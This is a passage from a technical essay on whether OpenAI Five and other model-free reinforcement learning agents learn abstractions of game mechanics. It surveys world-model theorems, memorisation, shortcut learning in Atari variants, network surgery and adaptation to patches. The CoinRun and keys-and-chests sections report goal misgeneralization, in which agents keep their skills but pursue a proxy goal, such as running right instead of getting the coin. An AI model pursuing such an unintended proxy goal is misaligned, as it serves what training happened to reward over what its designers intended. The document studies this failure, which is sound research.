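Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there from the first day, without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The Dota 2 equivalent would be an agent that finds out that armour now works differently and immediately plays about as well as possible. If it could do this for every conceivable change, the theorem would establish nearly everything Raiman and colleagues claimed about game mechanics. The exception is their claim that the agent uses what it knows.

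The conditions are demanding, however. The agent must cope with changes to all the variables in the environment, without retraining. The theorem assumes the agent is told what has changed, but this makes the result stronger, because an agent that had to find this out would need at least as much knowledge. The changes must also affect which policy is best. If one policy, such as retreating at low health, is best in every version of the environment, an agent can follow it and be perfectly robust without any causal model.

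The 2024 proof also excludes environments that the agent's own decision affects, which rules out every video game. The 2024 paper predicted that this restriction could be dropped, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops it. The 2025 paper also shows how to apply the result to sequences of decisions with partly hidden states. In its workshop version, the observer must know the utility function and which variables exist, and must have access to the agent's optimal policy for every mixture of changes.

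OpenAI kept training its agent after each patch, which weakens the conclusion further. When an agent receives new data after a change, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies only that the old and new data together determine the causal model. The part of the model that covers the new rule could have come entirely from the new data.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than generalising to new goals. A transition model can predict that two variables will change together on the next step without specifying whether one causes the other, and an agent can plan well with such a model. But if a patch alters just one of the variables, the agent has to know which way the causation runs to predict whether the other will change too. Evidence that OpenAI Five adapted to changes would therefore show more knowledge of the game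 than evidence that it could pursue many objectives.

### Randomness and hidden information

OpenAI Five chooses its actions partly at random and sees only part of the map, and the 2025 theorem covers neither case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. Random choice makes the recovered probabilities less precise. For P = 0.5, depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.2, the limit on the error rises from 0.08 to 0.13 when the agent randomises. The failure rate must also stay below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices carry no information about the environment.

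The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states of the environment and have no deadline, so a blind agent can fulfil them by moving at random until it has made the required number of tries. Its only real decision is which bet to take at the start, which requires knowing P. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be perfect without any knowledge of the environment. The result might also fail if delay were penalised, as it is by OpenAI Five's discount factor. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, avoid this oddity by recovering a model of the observations instead. They assume resets that let an observer recreate an agent's history and query it repeatedly.

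*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves the theorem that bears most directly on the LSTM's memory. Suppose the agent's current view is identical in two equally common situations. In one, a hidden enemy will attack within ten seconds with probability 80%; in the other, the probability is 20%. Only earlier events distinguish them. If the agent's memory is the same in both, it must bet the same way on whether the attack will come, and its average success is 50% however it bets. An agent that remembered the difference could succeed 80% of the time. The forgetful agent's success rate is 37.5% below that, so any agent with a smaller shortfall on these bets must have a different memory in each situation.

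Nayebi requires a low failure rate only on average over a family of tests, which is more realistic than requiring it on every goal. But the conclusion then depends on the tests, because a theorem of this kind can prove only that an agent must preserve the distinctions that clearly affect its success on them.

### Working backwards from value estimates

All of these proofs use the agent's choices. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use its value estimates instead. Many model-free agents learn Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

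Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over possible next states s′. The term in brackets is the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Q-learning, a standard training method, uses observed transitions to find the Q-values. Letcher and colleagues reverse this with their method, P-learning, which keeps the Q-values fixed and searches for the transition probabilities that best fit them.

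Q-values for one goal are often not enough to determine where an action leads. Suppose an action can lead to three states, whose bracketed terms are 0, 5 and 10, and its Q-value is 5. The action could lead to the middle state every time, or to each outer state half the time. If the agent also has Q-values for a second goal, for which the terms are 0, 10 and 0, the action's Q-value for that goal is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. Each new goal adds another equation for the transition probabilities. In an environment with random transitions, an observer generally needs as many goals as there are states. If each action has only one possible outcome, one goal is usually enough, because almost any reward function gives every state a different value.

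Letcher and colleagues tried P-learning on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained agents on four goals, each requiring the fingertip to reach a certain position. The learned Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the transition model that P-learning extracted from them had an error of 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal at goals the original agent had not been trained on: reaching a point twice as far away, putting the joints at particular angles, and making them turn at a particular speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also yielded more accurate models (the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98).

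An agent whose reward depended only on position still yielded an accurate model of speed, probably because the arm's future position depends on its current speed, so good value estimates have to take speed into account. In MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, agents trained on position goals and those trained on speed goals yielded nearly identical models. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so their errors were also similar.

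These are the most encouraging experiments for the OpenAI Five hypothesis, because the agents were model-free and had few goals. But both environments are small, fully visible and free of randomness. Letcher and colleagues also exclude agents that don't learn Q-values, and OpenAI Five's value function rates only states, not individual actions. In the Reacher experiment, the researchers extracted the model from the agent and used it to plan for the new tasks, so the agent did not perform those tasks itself.

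### OpenAI Five and the theorems' conditions

OpenAI Five met few of the conditions. It had one fixed reward and no way to receive a different goal, so nobody could offer it the pairs of bets that the 2025 proof depends on. It saw only part of the map. Some states in Dota 2 also can't be reached from others, since a destroyed tower stays destroyed until the next game. And because the opponents are part of the environment, any transition probabilities an observer recovered would reflect how they play as well as the game's rules.

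OpenAI Five's failure rate, δ, is also unknown, because it is measured against the best possible agent, and beating the world champions shows only that OpenAI Five played better than they did. The causal theorem also requires good decisions under every mixture of changes to every variable, but OpenAI Five faced only the patches the game's developer released, the variations OpenAI built into training, and a limited set of human players.

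None of this shows that OpenAI Five lacked a model. The theorems give conditions under which an agent must encode a model, but an agent can encode one without meeting those conditions. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might know its environment well but plan badly, in which case their procedure could miss what it knows.

Richens and colleagues are explicit that, even for an agent that meets the conditions, they prove only that its policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The theorem applies whatever the agent's design, so it would cover a huge table that listed the right first action for every goal. The table would be pure memorisation, but it would contain a world model in their sense because an observer could work out the transition probabilities from its entries. To distinguish such a table from a learned abstraction, researchers have to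 examine the network itself, as some have done with a model-free agent that plans in Sokoban.

### What a single reward makes useful

The theorems suggest that an agent with one fixed reward needs to learn only the mechanics that help it earn that reward, and only precisely enough to choose well. It could therefore have real abstractions of some mechanics and none of others, a view between the hypothesis and its rivals.

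Three imaginary versions of a fight show how much one reward can leave undetermined. The agent can attack or retreat, and it earns 1 for killing the enemy, loses 1 for dying, and gets 0 if it retreats or the enemy escapes. A patch then changes the rules so that an enemy who survives an attack always kills the attacker.

| World | Agent kills enemy | Agent dies | Enemy escapes | Value of attacking | Value after the patch |
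|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Before the patch, attacking is best in all three worlds, so an agent could play perfectly without encoding any difference between them. An agent that also estimates values must distinguish A from the others, but it can still treat B and C alike. After the patch, it should keep attacking in B and start retreating in C. An agent that knew only that an attack is worth 0.2 would have no basis for choosing. To adapt without retraining, it would need to know both how often attackers die and how often enemies escape. Its reward never required it to separate the two.

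Worlds B and C illustrate value equivalence, a term that Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. Two models are value-equivalent if they give the same values for the policies and rewards in question, even if they predict different next states. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a maze whose only reward is at the exit. The best achievable value of a square is γᵈ, where d is its distance from the exit. With γ = 0.9, every square three steps away is worth 0.729. If there are two such squares, the value of an action that leads to one of them doesn't reveal which. Letcher and colleagues also prove that, for environments with four or more states, in some cases no single reward function is enough to identify the transitions, even if the observer has the Q-values for every policy and discount factor.

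## The argument that training coverage and shortcuts explain robustness

If a single reward leaves many of a game's mechanics undetermined, an agent may play well without learning them. The rival explanation of OpenAI Five's robustness builds on this possibility. During 45,000 years of self-play in a game that OpenAI kept randomizing, the network could have learned to interpolate between a huge range of cases. It could also have learned thousands of local rules, such as chasing heroes who run away. Each rule might hold only in certain circumstances, but together they would give the agent a good response in almost any situation likely to arise in a match.

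This explanation predicts robustness in situations that training covered densely. The abstraction hypothesis predicts the same, so good play in ordinary matches doesn't favor either one. Their predictions differ when a change leaves a mechanic intact but breaks a regularity that accompanied it in training. For example, if heroes close to death nearly always run away in training, an agent could learn to choose whom to chase by comparing damage with health or by looking for heroes that are running away. If a healthy hero then runs away as a trick, only an agent using the second method would chase it. Researchers have mostly run tests of this kind on much simpler games than Dota 2.

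### Perfect scores from memory

A network can memorise a surprising amount without any sign of it in its training score. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained model-free agents on small mazes containing objects that either earn or cost reward. In the regular mazes, an object's type determined its value. In the random mazes, the researchers decided by chance whether to reverse the value of each object, and kept that decision whenever the same maze came up again. An agent could do well in the random mazes only by remembering them one by one. All the agents then played regular mazes they had never seen. The highest possible score was 2.1, and these are the results for the simplest type of maze:

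| Training mazes | Trained on regular: same mazes | Trained on regular: new mazes | Trained on random: same mazes | Trained on random: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents memorised 1,000 random mazes almost perfectly. In the regular mazes, every group reached the maximum score in training, but scores on new mazes ranged from useless to perfect. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports similar memorisation of random rewards in Thrower, a simulated throwing task.

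Researchers often add randomness to a test to catch agents that have memorised. Zhang and colleagues started agents at random places in their training mazes and sometimes made them repeat their previous move. Agents trained on only 10 mazes still scored highly under these conditions, but they failed on new mazes. An agent's ability to cope with small disturbances is therefore weak evidence that it has learned abstractions.

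These results come from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of a picture and so tend to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. Networks with and without this feature both scored 2.1 on 100 regular training mazes, but on new mazes the convolutional networks scored 1.2 and the others 0.9. Some of what looks like a learned abstraction may therefore come from the design of the network.

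### From 100 levels to an unlimited supply

OpenAI Five trained on far more than 1,000 situations, so it matters what happens to memorisation as variety grows. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with CoinRun, a game they designed for the purpose. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles or monsters. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like. Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps, whether it had 100 levels or an endless supply. Differences between the agents therefore came from the variety of their practice, and not the amount. The table gives the percentage of levels they solved, for a small convolutional network and a deeper one:

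| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The generalisation gap is the difference between success on training levels and on new ones. With 100 training levels it was about 33 percentage points, and with 16,000 it had almost disappeared. How much variety an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only the squares around it, the gap was 24 points with 1,000 levels and closed only at about 128,000.

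These results make it unlikely that an agent with training as varied as OpenAI Five's relied on memorising whole games. But the same program generated both the training levels and the new ones, so both sets shared any regularity it built in. A shortcut based on such a regularity would work equally well on both.

### A coin in the wrong place

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earns as much reward as going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on this version of the game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them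 to pursue the wrong goal.

The score alone can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repetition of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

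Langosco and colleagues then tested what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin. In training, the coin lay next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. Its value estimate, however, was highest just in front of the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. The policy had learned to go right, while the value function had learned to associate the wall with reward. This is a further reason for caution about the diamond result in Crafter, which concerned only the value function.

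In another of their games, agents collected keys and earned reward for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. They had retained the mechanic that keys open chests, at least well enough to use it, but pursued a goal that no longer made sense.

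### Familiar games with one thing changed

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, also tested a model-free agent on altered versions of a game it had mastered. The game was Breakout, in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, and the ball and paddle worked exactly as they had in training. When the researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the agent scored 0.6 on average, or 11.1 if it also received the positions of objects. Their own system, which learns rules of cause and effect and plans with them, scored 41.4.

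In another test, hitting a brick earned or lost a point depending on its colour. The colours were mixed in training, but in the test all the bricks that earned points were on one side. A player who knew what the colours meant would have aimed for that side, but the model-free agent showed no preference. These results are hard to interpret because Kansky and colleagues do not report how well the agent played standard Breakout, and they trained it on only 200,000 frames. Atari agents in later studies typically trained on hundreds of times as many.

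*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested a better-trained agent with a smaller change. In Amidar, a player moves around a grid and scores by covering each line segment for the first time, while avoiding enemies. The researchers filled in one segment before the game began. This put the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude.

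The researchers also tried filling in one to four segments at random, or starting the player in a random place. In both cases the agent mostly stood still, often until an enemy caught it. Agents trained on these versions earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward, so the versions themselves were not much harder. Amidar normally starts with the player in a fixed position and an empty grid, so the agent could not have met the altered starting states in training. Witty and colleagues consider performance in such unreachable states the real test of generalisation, because a good enough lookup table could handle every state that normal play can reach.

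### Pong with a motionless opponent

The most extensive tests of this kind use HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. Its first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version with more than 224 variations on over 33 games. HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. Most of the changes are meant to make the game easier or leave it about as hard, because a drop in score on a harder game might only reflect the added difficulty.

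The clearest case is Pong, a simple form of table tennis with a paddle on each side of the screen. The agent controls one paddle, and a short program controls the other, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The height of the program's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball.

To return the ball, a player needs to put the paddle where the ball will arrive. In the altered version, the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, while the ball and the agent's paddle move as before. Someone who understood the game would keep watching the ball and might not notice the change. The trained agents played worse because they had been using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height.

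This would have been hard to discover from what the agent responded to in the original game. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision, picked out the ball and both paddles, so an observer would naturally conclude that the agent was following the ball. To find out what the agent relied on, the researchers had to separate the ball from the paddle that tracked it.

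Other variations are even simpler. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, a mother tries to reach her joey, and one variation removes the monkeys and coconuts that could kill her. Blüml and colleagues tested their assumptions about difficulty with about 130 people. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and an altered version for 15 more. People did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bankheist, where the change added police cars that constantly chased the player, and clearly worse in MsPacman, where it rearranged the maze.

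Every type of deep learning agent lost much of its score in most of these games. The most robust agent, trained with a method called IMPALA, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. But the researchers chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the variations are not a fair sample of possible changes. On a broader set of about 30 variations, every agent's average score fell significantly, but the IMPALA agent's average stayed above that of expert human players on the original games.

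OpenAI Five received a list of game quantities, so failures of vision are less relevant to it. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received a list of objects and their properties. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, as one would expect, but most changes to gameplay still caused large drops in performance. Agents that chose actions with decision trees were the exception, losing less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. Giving an agent clean information about the game evidently doesn't stop it from learning shortcuts.

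### How much depends on the change

Two studies from October 2026 give a more mixed picture. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote Atari games from scratch so that researchers could alter the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the original games did worse under most modifications, including simplifications, and rarely did better. In some games, replacing the images of objects was enough to make agents that played from the screen fail. The agents also found the same shortcuts in some of the rewritten games as in the originals, so they probably come from the games and the training method rather than from chance in one training run.

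Delfosse and colleagues warn that not every modification is a meaningful test, because some change the objective or the best policy. For example, their system can turn a bonus into a penalty. An agent that keeps collecting the former bonus may understand how to reach it but has had no chance to learn that the reward has changed.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, found that a PPO agent playing from the screen lost only 7% of its score on the HackAtari variations they used. The 2025 study reported losses of more than half, but it used a different selection of variations and a different measure. The 2026 paper's agent lost 88% when the whole picture was shifted by a few pixels. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the changes tested.

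The study mainly tested what happens when designers build an abstraction into the input. In Asterix, a player collects objects such as cauldrons. If the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), the player should move five places to the right. The same is true if they are at (3, 4) and (3, 9), but an agent given the raw positions receives different numbers in each case. Subtracting the player's position from the cauldron's gives (0, 5) in both cases, so the agent has to learn the response only once.

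Derstroff and colleagues compared agents that were identical except that some received relative positions as input and others received absolute positions. Across 13 games, the agents with relative positions reached 1.10 times the human score, and those with absolute positions reached 0.54 times. When the researchers shifted everything on the screen, the agents with relative positions lost about 1% of their performance and those with absolute positions lost 50%. On the HackAtari variations, the losses were 4% and 30%, respectively.

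The agents with absolute positions illustrate the rival view. They had the information needed to discover the subtraction, which would have earned them much more reward. Instead, they apparently learned responses tied to particular places, which earned a moderate score but failed when the places changed.

### Were the agents ever under pressure to abstract?

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these agents trained on one fixed game. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle always shadowed the ball, so training did not push an agent that tracked the paddle to change. The reply is fair, since nothing in training distinguished the shortcut from the rule. Langosco and colleagues expect which of the two an agent learns to depend on which is easier to learn, and a shortcut is often easier.

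OpenAI Five's training differed in ways that help the defender. It played against a network that kept changing rather than a fixed program, so many cues that worked for a while would have stopped working. It also had far more experience than the Atari agents in the 2025 study, which trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed.

However, more training on the same situations isn't enough to make an agent robust. Witty and colleagues found that training for longer on an unchanging version of Amidar slightly reduced an agent's ability to cope with altered versions. Although OpenAI Five's opponents changed, they were all copies of one network, so a habit they all shared would have been as reliable in training as a rule of the game.

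Accepting this reply also means accepting that model-free learning doesn't lead to abstractions of game mechanics in general, since an agent would learn an abstraction only when training breaks the regularities the agent could rely on instead. OpenAI Five would have learned a particular mechanic only if its training happened to separate that mechanic from everything that usually accompanied it.

### One missing abstraction

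Another reply is that a failure shows that an agent lacks one abstraction, not all of them. The CoinRun agent had not learned what the coin was for, but it could still jump over obstacles and dodge monsters. Raiman and colleagues wrote of "some" learned abstraction, which a few dramatic failures would not refute.

The reply is logically correct. The critics' argument may be even weaker than the reply implies, because an agent can fail without lacking any abstraction. When shifting the image ruins an agent's play, the agent may still have sound rules about the game but no longer recognise the objects they apply to. Its behaviour would be the same if it lacked those rules.

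But a defender who replies that each failure is an isolated gap can't also treat good play as evidence that the agent has grasped the mechanics of the game as a whole. The CoinRun agent's skill at jumping is evidence only about jumping, and rather weak evidence, since Langosco and colleagues moved the coin but left the obstacles as they had been in training.

Some failures are also hard to describe as isolated. In Amidar, the agent stood still when the player's starting position changed. If it had abstractions for moving along lines and avoiding enemies, they helped it little without the familiar opening.

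### Why more variety does not settle the matter

The most promising reply is that failures become rarer as training becomes more varied. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agents became much better at going for it wherever it was. Witty and colleagues made their Amidar agent take 50 random actions at the start of each training game. This almost doubled its reward in the altered versions of the game, none of which had appeared in training.

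Variety in training helps most when it breaks a regularity that an agent could use as a shortcut. The agents that ignored the coin had trained on levels with many different layouts, but the coin was at the end of every level, so they did not learn to pursue it. Agents did learn this when training included a small number of levels with the coin elsewhere. Breaking the regularity may not be enough if the variation is narrow. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agents continued to use the corner as a cue until the region was quite large.

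Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a harder version of CoinRun with several coins. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4, as expected when an agent has less time to practise each level. But with an unlimited supply of levels, it rose to 16.0, whereas an agent that merely stored levels should have kept getting worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that greater variety made the agents more likely to learn skills that transfer between levels. This is good evidence against memorisation, but the skills could still be shortcuts, since a shortcut also transfers as long as the regularity it relies on holds.

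The best evidence that variety produces an abstraction comes from Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each CoinRun level, and it then coped with coins anywhere in the level. Interpolating between training positions can't explain success so far outside their range. But the new positions may have looked familiar to the agent, because CoinRun, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, centres the picture on the character. A coin just ahead then looks much the same in the middle of a level as near the end, so a rule for approaching nearby coins would work in both places.

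In general, a rising score on new levels can't show whether variety has produced a rule or filled gaps, because both processes can lead to exactly the same average. Imagine a game with 100 equally common kinds of monster, one in each level. One agent learns a separate response to each kind it meets. After n training levels, the chance that it has met a given kind is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is also its average success rate on new levels. A second agent needs to discover one general rule that works on every monster, and it has a 1% chance of doing so in each training level. After n levels, the chance that it has the rule is again 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The agents differ only when a new kind of monster appears:

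| Training levels | Separate responses: familiar kinds | General rule: familiar kinds | Separate responses: new kind | General rule: new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 0% | 63% |
| 500 | 99% | 99% | 0% | 99% |

Repeating the training would also help distinguish the two agents. After 100 levels, the first would score close to 63% in every run, while the second would score 100% in some runs and 0% in others. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the training five times for each number of levels, and the standard deviation of the scores on new levels was at most about 2 percentage points. That makes a single sudden discovery unlikely, but it doesn't rule out general rules, because an agent that learned many small rules at different times would also score about the same in every run.

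For OpenAI Five, another match between familiar heroes is like another level with familiar monsters. The equivalent of a new kind of monster would be a situation that its training could not have produced, such as one created by a patch released after training ended.

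## What adapting to a changed game shows

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as soon as its training ended in April 2019, so the agent never played on a later patch. Whenever Valve, Dota 2's developer, changed the game during training, OpenAI moved the agent to the new version and kept training it. The agent's record across patches is half of the evidence behind the 2019 hypothesis, and it doesn't separate what the agent could already do on a new version from what it learned there. Raiman and colleagues write that the agent could transfer "its knowledge across changes in the game environment", but they report no measurement of that transfer.

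### How surgery preserves behaviour

OpenAI changed its agent as the researchers revised the network and its inputs, as they gradually let the agent use more of the game, and as Valve released patches. These changes came roughly every two weeks, and training a strong agent from scratch took months, so OpenAI used surgery to keep the trained parameters.

The aim of surgery is that the new network should initially act just as the old one did. In any game state s, a program called the encoder, E, turns the state into a list of inputs, and the policy π turns the inputs into probabilities for each action. If the researchers add inputs, they have a new encoder Ê and need a new policy π̂ that satisfies

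π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s

Setting the new weights to zero achieves this. Suppose part of the network takes two inputs, 3 and 2, and multiplies them by a small matrix W. The researchers then add a third input, such as the time until the next bonus item appears, which is currently 5. The new matrix Ŵ has an extra column of zeros:

```
W = [ 1   2 ]        Ŵ = [ 1   2   0 ]
    [ 0  -1 ]            [ 0  -1   0 ]
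```

The old outputs are 1×3 + 2×2 = 7 and 0×3 − 1×2 = −2. The new outputs are 7 + 0×5 = 7 and −2 + 0×5 = −2, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. If the new column held random weights such as 0.8 and −1.5, the outputs would change to 11 and −9.5. Berner and colleagues warn that such noise makes the agent play badly and causes large updates that destroy what it has learned.

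The network can still learn to use the new input even though that input's weights start at zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, which here is 5, not 0. If the bonus timer is useful, its weights move away from zero.

New units inside the network get random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so they start out different from one another but have no effect yet. This doesn't work for an LSTM, whose units feed back into themselves. When OpenAI doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units in August 2018, it gave the new weights small random values, as large as possible without noticeably weakening the agent's play.

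Surgery couldn't remove inputs cleanly, so obsolete ones stayed in the network as constants. One leftover was a set of 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment. A team member later found that setting them all to zero gave the agent a win rate of about 55% against the unaltered version. The researchers could not explain why zero was special.

The equation preserves the old network's behaviour whether or not that behaviour depends on abstractions. If the old network had stored a separate response to each situation, the new one would start with the same responses. An agent that keeps its skill after gaining an input therefore shows only that the arithmetic worked. In their surgery paper, Raiman and colleagues added 12 inputs per hero to the network that had played against OG and could transfer 98.68% of its parameters automatically. This figure measures how much of the network the new inputs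 left unchanged, and it is not evidence about what the parameters represent.

### What changed in the game

In their log, Berner and colleagues group the surgeries under 15 dates. On seven of these dates, OpenAI changed only the inputs or the network. The other eight changed the game itself or what the agent could do in it:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 17 August 2018 | Version 7.19: new items and abilities |
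| 18 August 2018 | One courier per team instead of one per hero |
| 27 September 2018 | More heroes |
| 12 October 2018 | A new item, the Bottle |
| 28 November 2018 | A new item, the Divine Rapier |
| 14 December 2018 | Control of "buyback"; use of consumable items on allies |
| 20 December 2018 | Version 7.20: new items, an extra item slot, a changed map |
| 5 April 2019 | Version 7.21: new items and abilities |

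Even a large patch doesn't necessarily test whether an agent has learned a mechanic. At the start of each training game, OpenAI randomly varied the heroes' armour, movement speed, magic resistance, strength and several other properties. If a patch made a hero slightly slower, the new speed was probably within the range the agent had already trained on.

The agent's inputs already reflected other changes, as they may have done with the armour formula. When a patch made a spell recharge more slowly, the agent didn't need to learn the new recharge time, because the game supplied the correct countdown. People at OpenAI also did some of the adapting by writing the item-buying scripts and making small adjustments to the reward when the version changed.

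New items and abilities were harder to adapt to. The network received each one as a new name, and it could not have learned what that name meant from earlier games. No abstraction would have helped until the agent had some experience of the effects, so it had to learn them after the patch.

The courier rule is the clearest case of a change that undermined something the agent had learned. Until August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier to deliver items. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the steady supply of healing items led the agent to develop its style of constant attack, since its heroes rarely had to withdraw. OpenAI switched to a single, vulnerable courier six days before publishing that account and expected the agent to play worse for a while. The agent lost both of its games at the tournament that week. OpenAI did not blame the courier, and the opponents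 were much stronger than those the agent had beaten earlier that month, so the losses are weak evidence about how well it had adjusted.

### Playing a new version before learning it

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis would come from a zero-shot test, in which researchers install a patch, stop all learning and measure how well the agent plays. Berner and colleagues report no such measurement for any patch. They write that after version upgrades "the old policy played well enough in the new environment" to adapt smoothly, but an agent could lose much of its skill and still play well enough to keep learning.

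OpenAI had a suitable opportunity for the test after each surgery, when it set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimizer's internal averages could adjust. The agent kept playing during that time but did not learn. However, OpenAI's usual rating system would have been a poor measure, because it rated the agent against a pool made up mostly of its own earlier versions, which also had to play on the new version of the game. If a patch made the agent and its opponents equally worse, the ratings would not change.

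One published curve comes close to a zero-shot test. To chart the agent's progress, OpenAI had copies saved throughout training play on game version 7.21d, the one used against OG. Most of these copies had never trained on that version. Berner and colleagues say the comparison is biased against the older agents, and they believe this contributes to a bend in the curve around the time of the buyback change and the move to version 7.20. If they are right, not having trained on 7.21d made the older agents play noticeably worse. The curve can't show how much worse, because the later agents had also trained for longer.

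OpenAI's precautions suggest that it didn't expect an agent to adapt smoothly to every change. Where possible, it phased changes in, slowly raising the share of training games played under the new conditions from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, the researchers went back and tried again more slowly.

OpenAI had seen the problem with abrupt changes in buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once. A script decided when to use buyback until OpenAI handed the decision to the network. When the handover was abrupt, the network at first used buyback worse than the script had. The agent then changed its overall strategy to suit games in which every player misused buyback, and its skill dropped significantly. Berner and colleagues describe this as a common problem, in which changing one behaviour can force the agent to relearn large parts of its strategy unnecessarily.

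The episode is some evidence against OpenAI Five having separate, reusable rules, since an agent with such rules could have corrected its use of buyback and left the rest of its play alone. But changing strategy was also a reasonable response, because the best way to fight opponents is different when they waste their gold on buyback.

### New heroes

Adding a hero tests transfer in another way, because a new hero has unfamiliar abilities but follows the same rules of movement, damage and armour. An agent that has learned those rules in general form should need less practice with each additional hero.

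Berner and colleagues tried this in small training runs of about a week, with batches an eighth the size of those in their full-scale runs. They trained agents on hero pools of different sizes, then tested all of them with the same five heroes. Early training with 80 heroes went at about 0.8 times the speed of training with 17, so the agent needed about 25% more training to reach the same rating.

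A given hero appears on a given team in 5/17 (29%) of games when the pool has 17 heroes, but in only 5/80 (6%) when it has 80. Even after 25% more training, the agent trained with 80 heroes had only about a quarter as much practice with each test hero, yet it played them equally well. Most of what it needed must therefore have carried over from other heroes.

This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's agents learned something general, but it doesn't show that they learned game mechanics. A beginner at Dota 2 gains most by learning to collect gold, stay near teammates and attack towers, and these skills are much the same for any hero. The details of each hero's spells matter more at higher levels of skill, and these runs stopped long before the agents reached them.

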